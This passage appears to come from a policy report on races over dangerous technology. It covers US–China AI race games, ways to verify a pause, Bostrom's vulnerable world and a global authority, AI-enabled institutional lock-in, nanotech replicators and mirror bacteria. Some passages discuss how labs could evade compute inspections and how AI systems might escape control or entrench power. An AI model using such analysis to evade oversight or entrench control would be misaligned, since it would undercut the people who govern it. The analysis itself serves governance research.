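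The severity of the disaster stops mattering in this example only because the rival will race anyway. If the rival would pause, racing raises the risk from zero to 12%, so a worse disaster is a stronger reason to hold back. Tan's argument is therefore most convincing once both sides have given up on a joint pause. The argument also suggests that frightening governments about AI may achieve little unless they are given reason to believe that rivals will stop.

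*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) places the danger in a wider contest between the United States and China. In the basic game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The contest becomes less stable with the prospect of AI-derived "wonder weapons", the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and, more surprisingly, repeated play.

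Root finds a possible way out only after adding existential and other large-scale risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against proliferation. This does not imply that they would stop their own programmes, since two powers can agree to keep a technology from everyone else while still competing over it.

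### Rivals who see different dangers

Rivals may also disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess it in the same way, and say cooperation requires this. Suppose instead that, in the worked example, state A believes the risks are 12% and 15%, while state B believes they are 2% and 5%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects a payoff of −13.3 from a mutual race and −17.3 from pausing alone. A government that thinks the risk is low can therefore draw a more pessimistic rival into a race that the rival considers much worse than a joint pause.

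Rival states could also agree that AI is dangerous while each trusts only itself to control it. Suppose each puts the risk at 2% if its own system wins and 12% if the rival's does. Racing alone is then worth 7.8 to each state, and pausing while the rival races is worth −17.3. A mutual race with even odds is worth the average, about −4.7. Each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and might even cite the other's recklessness as a reason to hurry.

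To change this belief, each government would need evidence about its own systems rather than warnings about AI in general. The evidence could be a failure at home that its engineers had thought impossible, or results from tests that experts from both countries had designed together. Sharing better safety methods would make the rival's system less dangerous, but it could also convince both governments that racing is now safe enough.

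Roussel and colleagues point out that states are not single decision-makers either. A US president, for example, faces elections every four years. Officials who would get credit for a breakthrough but might be out of office before a disaster may judge the risk differently from the country they represent.

### Checking that a rival has paused

Even if two governments agree about the danger, each still needs to know whether the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect, because a state in a stag hunt doesn't want to cheat and races only if it thinks its rival is racing. They add that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other is holding back.

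The 12% and 15% example partly supports them. In that example, a state has to be about 55% sure that its rival has paused. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and inspectors would catch a cheat 60% of the time and never accuse an honest state. A clean report then raises its confidence to 71%, which is enough.

Much weaker verification is acceptable in this example only because the harm from losing is set at just 6. People who want to race think losing would be a catastrophe. If the harm is 60, so that a safe race between equals is worth −25 to each, the state needs to be about 90% sure that its rival will hold back, and inspectors have to catch about 89% of cheats. A large gap between the payoffs of mutual restraint and mutual racing lowers the required confidence if it comes from the danger of AI, but not if it comes from how bad losing would be, which is the premise Katzke and Futerman adopt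 from those who want to race.

Good verification could also restrain a state that would like to cheat. In the 2% and 5% example, cheating is worth 7.8 if it stays secret and −3.1 if the rival finds out in time to join the race on equal terms. Cheating therefore has a negative expected value when the chance of being found out that early exceeds about 72%.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this balance is easiest to achieve when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones, and when it isn't deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think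 a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. States could also keep their military AI in separate buildings, away from inspectors.

This separation may be difficult in practice. The companies trying to build AGI also sell general-purpose models, so the project an agreement has to stop might be the next version of a commercial product.

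Chips are the most promising thing to check, because few factories can make advanced ones and training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. An agreement might begin with a register of chips and inspections to confirm where they are. Satellites and records of electricity use could help reveal undeclared data centres. Inspectors would then need to find out what the chips were doing. Large training runs require groups of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while smaller groups can answer customers' questions separately. Limiting the connections between groups could therefore make large runs much harder. Chips might also keep secure records of a model as it trains, so that inspectors could rerun small parts of the training and check that the results match the records.

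Governments can already use satellites, energy data, auditors and whistleblowers to check on AI training. Chip-based checks are much less mature, and no international agreement relies on them yet. A state that owns a chip can take it apart, so any secure record would have to withstand tampering by that state's best engineers. Chips already in use may also lack the necessary features. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues still listed the lack of verification mechanisms as a possible obstacle to a moratorium.

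Even reliable chip records would miss any chips a government hid before registration began. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they needed. Laboratories could keep looking for those algorithms during a pause, perhaps with AI systems whose research would look much like ordinary commercial use. If they succeeded, a cheat would need less time to finish with each year of the pause. The two governments would have to keep agreeing on tighter limits on computing power as methods improved.

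## The view that only a common authority can remove the danger

Two governments that agree to stop an AI race each know that the other can restart it. Some theorists conclude that safety requires an authority able to overrule every state. Bostrom makes the fullest argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although he presents it as one consideration among several and does not say that the world should build such an authority.

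### Black balls in the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after seeing its colour, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

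According to Bostrom's hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Most people and governments in this condition are largely self-interested, but a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

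He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| **2a** | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation |
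| **2b** | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| **0** | A technology carries a hidden risk that careful people miss | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into a different form of matter |

A weapon that is somewhat hard to make can still belong in the same category as easy nukes if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a world in which a semi-skilled team of five could build one small atomic bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year producing a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The pathogen is more dangerous because it replicates itself, so one release can do harm that would otherwise take hundreds of separate attacks.

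A replicator could also fit the strangelets case if its makers did not know it was dangerous, as might have happened with mirror bacteria. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with the safe first strike, because a leading developer may have to either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

An accident can belong in the same group as a first strike because rivalry can cause both. Bostrom's example is the first nuclear test. Physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. If they had instead found a 1% chance, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. The resulting disaster would have been an accident caused by rivalry, and more careful physicists could not have prevented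 it. Rivalry could cause many of the AI accidents that people fear in the same way.

### Why the general remedies are policing and governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and governing states much more effectively.

Restricting technology in general would mean stopping nearly all invention worldwide, which he thinks would be harmful enough to count as an existential catastrophe. But he favours holding back particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as systems that monitor disease outbreaks. This delays the danger but is not enough if defence stays harder than attack.

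Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the danger from easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose that devastation would take between one and a million such people, and that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain the number needed. Halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 30% of one tenfold range, and there are six ranges, so the chance is about 5%. Motives matter more when only a few states are dangerous. For example, two nuclear powers as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from a first-strike advantage.

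For easy nukes, Bostrom therefore turns to policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Domestic policing would not prevent a safe first strike, because the danger comes from governments themselves. It might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on strong control over taxpayers and conscripts. The remedy here is an institution that can forbid states from using the technology and inspect them as closely as necessary. A deadly, easily made pathogen would require both domestic policing and such an institution, because one country that refused to monitor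 its citizens would endanger all the others.

By this reasoning, a race between a few governments to build superintelligence calls for authority over those governments, but does not require everyone to wear a camera. The case for universal surveillance applies to AI only if dangerous systems become cheap enough for small groups to build or run.

Bostrom earlier used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. In the forum post *Singleton*, such an order is acceptable only if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. The vulnerable world hypothesis sets no such standard. Bostrom says one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would meet its requirements.

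### Would rivalry itself produce a world state?

Scholars of international relations have their own versions of this debate. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) contrasts those who envision a formal world state, such as Alexander Wendt, with those who favour a much looser system, notably Daniel Deudney.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that rivalry will eventually abolish itself. People and states struggle for recognition, meaning that they want others to treat them as having a standing of their own. Because no authority stands above states, they also compete militarily, and the competition makes weapons and wars more destructive. As the cost of fighting grows, even strong states find it harder to deny recognition to weaker ones. Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages, each of which fails to satisfy the demand for recognition until the last:

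1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anyone else's right to exist, and the weak perish.
2. In a society of states, governments recognise one another's sovereignty, but war remains legitimate and their people still die in it.
3. In a world society, states must settle disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor.
4. Under collective security, all states defend each victim, but any of them can withdraw its support.
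5. In a world state, a common authority has a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and members can no longer withdraw.

Wendt compares this to the growth of an embryo, which has no plan to become an adult but will become one unless disease or death intervenes. A civilisation that destroyed itself at the second stage would be like an embryo that died. It would not refute the theory, so the theory gives no assurance that ours will survive. Wendt also guesses that a world state will take up to a hundred years to emerge, which could be too late if governments have only a few years to bring an AI race under control.

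Nuclear weapons raise another doubt, because they made war between great powers enormously destructive, yet those powers kept their sovereignty and relied on deterrence. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon objects that very little in human affairs is certain, and that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the choices and conditions that could make one possible.

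### Security without a single ruler

Deudney agrees that technology has changed the scale of politics, and Wendt credits him with showing how much it has increased the damage war does and the area a state can govern. But Deudney draws a different conclusion in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people in an area can live safely without a common government if they can do little violence to one another, but that anarchy becomes too dangerous when they can destroy one another quickly, as nuclear powers can.

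A single ruler is dangerous too, because nothing restrains the ruler's violence. Deudney thinks republics found a third arrangement, in which the parts of a political order restrain one another and none can use force freely. He calls it "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their militias and much of their independence. For the nuclear age he recommends deep arms control, in which states bind one another so that no leader can use the weapons quickly or alone.

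For AI, this might mean that a training run above a certain size could start only if several governments, each holding part of a digital key, approved it. Such a veto works well for stopping a known actor from doing something, but less well when safety requires someone to act, for example by searching a laboratory in a country that refuses to supervise it. Mutual restraint therefore seems better suited to a race between a few large projects than to pathogens that are cheap to make.

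The American example also ended in civil war. Deudney's arrangement works only if its members keep accepting the limits, and a commitment problem makes that doubtful. Its important advantage over a world state is that governments would not have to hand all their weapons to an institution that might turn on them. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, are closer to Deudney than to Wendt on this point. They call for a global security architecture that keeps competing actors stable enough to build a society in which humans and AI can coexist, so they assume that the competition will continue.

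### Tyranny with no outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a common authority might be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. In a passage reproduced in *What the Future Holds*, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao.

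Caplan thinks succession was the main difficulty for totalitarian regimes, which last only if their next leaders still believe in them. A regime with freer rivals has to let promising officials learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but those officials may then lose their faith in the regime. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind. He therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem as the main technological danger.

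On Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years at 5%. He admits this is a guess. The figure includes futures in which no world government forms, so if the chance of one forming were 20%, the chance of it becoming a lasting tyranny would be one in four. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating a world government, though he also says he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect of lasting global totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers that outcome unlikely because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

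A world government could go wrong even without becoming tyrannical. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and voters who already know too little about national politics would know even less about global politics.

### How advanced AI could make institutions last

If Caplan is right, even a world tyranny would eventually have trouble finding loyal successors. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove this difficulty. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

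Human institutions change because their founders die and later generations misunderstand or reject the original aims. An AI system doesn't have to die, and engineers can copy it exactly. An institution could store AI systems that embody its goals, use them to interpret those goals in new situations, and restore the stored copy whenever a working version began to drift from them. It could also use AI systems to replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise join a revolt.

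Copying protects strongly against error. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and the institution repairs damaged copies by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that corrupted copies outnumber sound ones in a given year is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and a flaw in the original design would appear in every copy.

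The claim therefore assumes that developers can build AGI able to do all the institution's essential work, and can make it reliably pursue the goals they give it. It also assumes that the institution has enough power to defeat any challenger, perhaps because most of the world's military and economic powers have agreed to support it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would then be possible, which does not mean that anyone will choose it.

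The hardest assumption to grant is probably that AI will reliably pursue its assigned goals, since much of the case for a common authority rests on the fear that it won't. A world government that depends on AI might lose control of it if nobody solves that problem. Solving it would reduce the fear of an accident but make a permanent dictatorship easier to build. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century may be the most important in history, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that his discussion of such long-lasting societies was "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion drew on informal notes by Riedel, which the later paper develops much further.

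The same technology could preserve limits on power, such as regular elections or a right to leave. But the founders would have to choose those limits before the institution became too strong to change.

### Conflict on the way, and errors afterwards

Even a benevolent authority might be dangerous to create. A state that gives up its weapons cannot easily recover them if the authority turns hostile, so Fearon's commitment problem applies to joining the authority as well as to making peace. If one superpower tried to impose its authority, as the vulnerable world hypothesis would allow, its rivals might go to war before it became dominant.

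Members might also try to leave later. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* (Pavković, 2015) discusses this problem, which the political theorist Luis Cabrera had raised about a world state built to prevent nuclear war. The authority could let members secede and risk their rearming, or fight to keep them and risk starting the kind of war it existed to prevent.

A single authority also changes which mistakes are likely. If ten governments each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a catastrophic project, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%, compared with 5% if a single authority decides for everyone. If each also has an independent 5% chance of wrongly forbidding a valuable safeguard, the chance that all ten forbid it is negligible, but a single authority would still do so 5% of the time, and no other country would be free to show that it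 was wrong. Bostrom recognises this danger, warning that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. Unity might also slow innovation.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion and make ordinary people timid and conformist. He says little about these drawbacks because they are already well known, and he doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh them. But he gives several replies to people who would rather wait until a black ball appears.

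A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a published discovery might give the world only days or hours of warning. International agreement can also take decades, even when the danger is obvious. During the Cold War, the superpowers faced the threat of annihilation and could have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, yet they made only limited cuts to their arsenals.

Bostrom also suggests building surveillance in advance but leaving most of it switched off. Several independent bodies might have to approve each use, and the system could hide any information that an investigator didn't need. This is a form of mutual restraint similar to Deudney's. Bostrom admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He thinks even a net increase in the risk of tyranny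 might be worth accepting if it protected civilisation from easy mass destruction.

Finally, he stresses that the hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. But the authority could still go beyond those limits, for example by using cameras meant for finding people who are building bombs to find people who are organising a strike.

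### An authority over one technology

A narrower authority would avoid some of these dangers. It could control one technology and leave states sovereign in everything else, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence while developing other kinds of AI. An international body could enforce such a ban by inspecting chip factories and large data centres. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

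Such a body might be enough for a race between a few governments. It would not need to watch ordinary citizens, and its members could keep their armies, which would make it much harder for the body to become a world tyranny. This depends on giving it the power to forbid superintelligence but not to build it, because a body that built superintelligence for everyone would hold the decisive advantage that each rival had feared another would gain.

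An international authority that covered only AI would still have to overrule a nuclear power that refused inspection, and its inspectors would have no obvious way to do that. The other members might have to threaten sanctions or sabotage, which would bring back much of the danger of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The authority also wouldn't protect against a "black ball" from another field, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom warns that this kind of protection covers only some scenarios and may be temporary.

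The greatest difficulty for a narrow AI authority may be that training a dangerous system will require fewer and fewer chips. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve the number every year. Inspectors could begin with a few enormous data centres, but after ten years they would have to find every group of about a hundred chips. By then the problem would resemble easy nukes much more than a race between governments, and the authority would need many of the surveillance powers that its narrow mandate was supposed to avoid.

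## Are self-replicating systems weapons or a danger to their makers?

Whether self-replicating systems are weapons or a danger to their makers depends mostly on whether the makers can control them. A government has little use for a weapon it can't aim or stop. If a system would spread to its maker's own cities, every country shares the danger and has a reason not to build it. If the maker could confine it to an enemy or call it back, whoever built it first would gain an advantage, and rivals would have a reason to race. The answer may differ for machines, organisms and software.

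The danger to the maker also depends on whether the replicator is a factory or a weapon. A factory that builds more factories could produce ordinary weapons in enormous numbers without leaving its owner's territory. A germ or computer worm does its damage by spreading, so its maker has to worry about where it will spread next.

### How much warning growth leaves

After 60 doublings, a single copy becomes about 10¹⁸ copies. That many typical bacteria would weigh about a tonne. After 30 doublings there are only about a billion, which would weigh about a milligram. Defenders who find the outbreak at that point, when it is a billionth of its final size, have only 30 doublings left to respond.

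With a doubling time of 20 minutes, close to the record for natural bacteria, the whole process takes 20 hours and the defenders have ten hours left. With a doubling time of one day, it takes 60 days and they have 30 days left.

Making detectors a thousand times as sensitive lets defenders detect the population only ten doublings earlier, which is about three hours in the fast case and ten days in the slow one. Destroying 90% of the copies once sets the population back by a little over three doublings. To hold it steady, defenders have to remove half the copies in every doubling time.

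This is close to a worst case, because real populations run short of food and space. Often only the copies at the edge of a colony have anything left to consume, and the population then grows much more slowly than it would by repeated doubling.

### The nanotechnology debate

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, name the physicist Freeman Dyson, who lectured on the subject in 1972, as perhaps one of the first scientists to worry about artificial replicators loose in nature. K. Eric Drexler made the worry famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This danger, which became known as the "gray goo" problem, could start with a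 simple laboratory accident and would threaten everyone, including the makers of the replicators.

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was more worried about self-replicating factories than self-spreading germs. He thought a germ programmed for genocide would be "dangerous to its creators", probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. But assemblers that copied themselves every 15 minutes could multiply until they ran out of materials or energy, perhaps within hours, and then build weapons. A complete military build-up might take as little as a day.

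In such a race, each generation of replicators that a state falls behind roughly halves its strength relative to its rival's. A state that starts two hours late is eight generations behind, so its rival has 256 times as many machines. If both have equal resources, the late starter catches up about two hours after the leader runs out of materials. The leader therefore has the usual incentive for preventive war, to attack before its rival catches up, but only a few hours to act on it rather than years.

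Gubrud expected trouble even between equal powers, because their swarms of tiny weapons would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where each side could attack the other almost instantly, and missile submarines could no longer hide. He thought inspectors could confirm that nobody was producing weapons on this scale, but only if governments agreed on inspections before a crisis.

He added that advanced AI could create much the same problem without assemblers, since a fully automated industry could in principle build more of itself. It would do so more slowly, though, and the speed determines how much a late start matters. If automated factories took a year to double, a two-hour delay would be trivial, and a one-year delay would leave a state with half its rival's capacity. Governments have managed larger imbalances without going to war.

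In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated what might slow down the accident Drexler described. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else limited replication, its descendants could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours.

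Several things would limit the replicators. They would need about 30 days to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from a single starting point. A shortage of sulphur might slow the designs of the time by a factor of up to 41. Replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would take some 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to spot. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would give vigilant watchers an early warning.

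His figures are more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. An accident has one starting point, but an attacker who seeded a million sites could reduce the spreading time from 30 days to about 40 minutes. In his "gray dust" scenario, airborne machines that live on sunlight and air multiply until they block out the sun. Existing instruments might first detect them at 1% of the density needed to do this, about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. On his assumptions, dust monitors a million times as sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours of warning. The machines would then shade one another and their numbers would stop growing exponentially, which would give defenders a chance to catch up.

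But the defenders would need their own nanorobots. Freitas proposed sweeping the air with a fine net, carried by 88 kilograms of defensive robots launched from each of a million sites. These robots would not copy themselves, but a country able to make them would already have mastered much of the dangerous technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted scientists to give up research into such technology, said a shield of this kind looked too dangerous to deploy. Freitas and Merkle argued that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mainly slow responsible groups working on defences. Freitas did favour an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and reproduce in nature, though not on simulating them.

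Drexler came to think that manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that fixed machinery in a small factory could make large products, including another factory, without any part being able to roam or live off natural materials. Designers could also keep the instructions outside the machines and transmit them step by step, so that copying would stop if transmission stopped. They thought free-living replicators would be difficult to build, with little incentive to try, and said governments should prohibit them. They considered ordinary weapons made with nanotechnology a greater danger.

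Their argument is a reason to think gray goo is less likely, but the danger of an arms race is just as great, because a government at war would want a replicating factory that stays indoors and obeys its owner.

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and some researchers doubt that one is possible. Gubrud thought one might arrive within the first few decades of this century. That period is not quite over, but the race he predicted has not begun. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, writes that the suggestion of a new class of weapons altering the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". The strategic arguments were about what would happen if assemblers existed, so the lack of assemblers doesn't refute them, but it does show that a detailed analysis of a technology's consequences is little evidence of when the technology will arrive.

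### Mirror bacteria

Most large molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

Many defences against bacteria depend on molecules fitting together. Immune systems recognise the shapes of molecules on an invader, and enzymes break down molecules that fit them. A mirror molecule often doesn't fit, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants without provoking an adequate immune response. The viruses and predatory microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment like an invasive species.

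In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and several of the scientists had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term research goal. Those scientists' change of mind is better evidence than a warning from outsiders would be, because they had a research goal to give up. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that the German Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings.

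Nobody has observed how a mirror bacterium behaves, and the claim that one would certainly destroy all life goes well beyond the evidence. It could use fewer nutrients than its natural relatives, although those without handedness would still be available to it. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a news article in Russian, reports that British scientific advisers have noted that a mirrored structure might make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, even while helping it evade the immune system. These doubts affect the probability of a catastrophe more than the case for caution, because scientists could not safely resolve them by releasing the organism.

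The scientists who issued the 2024 warning said that mirror bacteria would not be possible for at least a decade, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) agreed with the 2024 estimate, but thought that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might take less time, perhaps with help from AI. Many governments and some companies could afford that, so cost alone will not prevent such an effort.

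Creating mirror bacteria would bring a much smaller reward than winning an AI race. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules, such as candidates for drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without a living mirror cell. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when governments began trying to control them. They know of no one who is trying to create mirror bacteria. They want public and private funders to refuse to pay for such work, and governments to draw red lines that don't restrict most of synthetic biology. Scientists have not yet agreed on where those lines should be.

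Governments have been slow to respond to mirror life. In July 2026, RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* noted that they had not yet set out policies on it. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* has since reported that US government documents mention mirror organisms and that restrictions on dangerous research may follow.

### Why RAND wants the United States to abstain

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which the RAND Corporation published in July, is the fullest plan for preventing mirror life. Kalra and colleagues suggest that a scientist or government might try to create it because they reject the warnings, think the risks are controllable, or assume that it could serve as a controllable biological weapon. Evidence could change each of these beliefs about the organism, which is why Kalra and colleagues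 put so much weight on sharing research and assessing the risks jointly with other scientific powers, especially China.

They warn that an agreement among allies alone could create a security dilemma and provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. If the United States and its allies restricted the relevant research and kept their discussions private, China might suspect them of hiding a weapons programme or trying to hold back Chinese biology. It might then begin secret work, which would seem to confirm the allies' fears. An exclusive agreement would also leave out some of the laboratories most able to create the organism. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy infeasible anyway, because the materials and skills exist in many countries.

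They recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. A state that stays out of an AI race may lose everything to the winner, but forgoing mirror life gives up nothing useful, because a second uncontrollable organism would not protect a state from the first.

Suppose the United States suspects that a rival is running a project with a 10% chance of releasing a self-replicating organism. If the suspicion is correct and the United States starts a similar project with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one release rises to 19%, and the country is no safer from the rival's organism. If the suspicion is wrong, the American project raises the risk from zero to 10%. Abstaining is better in both cases, so unlike in a stag hunt, the United States has reason to abstain even if it doesn't trust its rival.

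This reasoning assumes that mirror bacteria can't be aimed and that nobody can protect against them. A country that secretly developed a reliable defence might see them as a weapon that would spare its own people. A government could hope to protect its population from an ordinary pathogen by vaccination, but against mirror bacteria it would also have to protect its crops, livestock and wild ecosystems, which seems far harder. Kalra and colleagues would treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies", while Cuéllar and colleagues think countermeasures would probably fail to stop the spread. If research on countermeasures goes ahead, doing it openly and jointly would make it less likely that any government gained, or seemed to gain, a private defence.

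### The Soviet programme and the missing arms race

The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against the idea that governments avoid weapons that might harm their own people. It lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people, according to Cross and Carus (2025) in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. It continued after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975. It also continued after anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

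It is hard to find a strategic purpose for this effort. Cross and Carus say there is so little evidence of how the Soviet armed forces meant to use biological weapons that the military may never have developed a battlefield doctrine for them. The programme is therefore evidence that a large bureaucracy can work on a dangerous weapon for decades without a clear plan for using it. Other countries' programmes often began with influential scientists who saw that germs could become weapons but had only vague ideas about their military value. Those motives are uncomfortably close to the ones on RAND's list.

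US intelligence also grossly underestimated the size of the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War, and a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of that conflict. A small mirror-life project would probably be harder to detect, because it would need no munitions or specially trained troops.

This weakens any agreement that relies on catching cheats, but it weakens the case for abstaining less. By the end of the 1960s the United States had closed its own biological weapons programme, and it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence while the Soviet programme continued. There is no obvious sign that the Soviet Union gained an advantage from this. Governments can also overestimate a rival's capabilities, as the Allies did in the Second World War when they developed biological weapons so that they could retaliate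 against Germany. An American mirror-life programme based on a similar mistake could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Cross and Carus think a biological arms race is highly unlikely. Only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War.

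Cross and Carus give more weight to biological weapons' poor military value than to any moral taboo. Contagious germs are hard to control, and COVID-19 probably made a deliberate release even less attractive. Arms races have usually involved large weapons that rivals could see and count, such as battleships and missiles. States hide biological programmes and rarely keep stockpiles, so a rival can't tell how much it would need to match them, and a secret arsenal can't deter anyone. For a decade Russia has accused the United States and others of developing biological weapons, but there is no evidence that this has led any country to start a programme.

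States' past use of biological weapons also suggests that they want weapons they can aim. The assassinations that Cross and Carus discuss used toxins such as ricin, which cannot reproduce. They know of only one case in which someone considered an infectious agent instead. They expect future biological attacks to be small and deniable, such as assassinations, sabotage, and attacks on crops or livestock.

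They say the number of states suspected of having programmes is historically low, but this count depends on intelligence services that they also describe as largely unable to detect covert programmes, so the true number could be higher. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and that Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive purposes.

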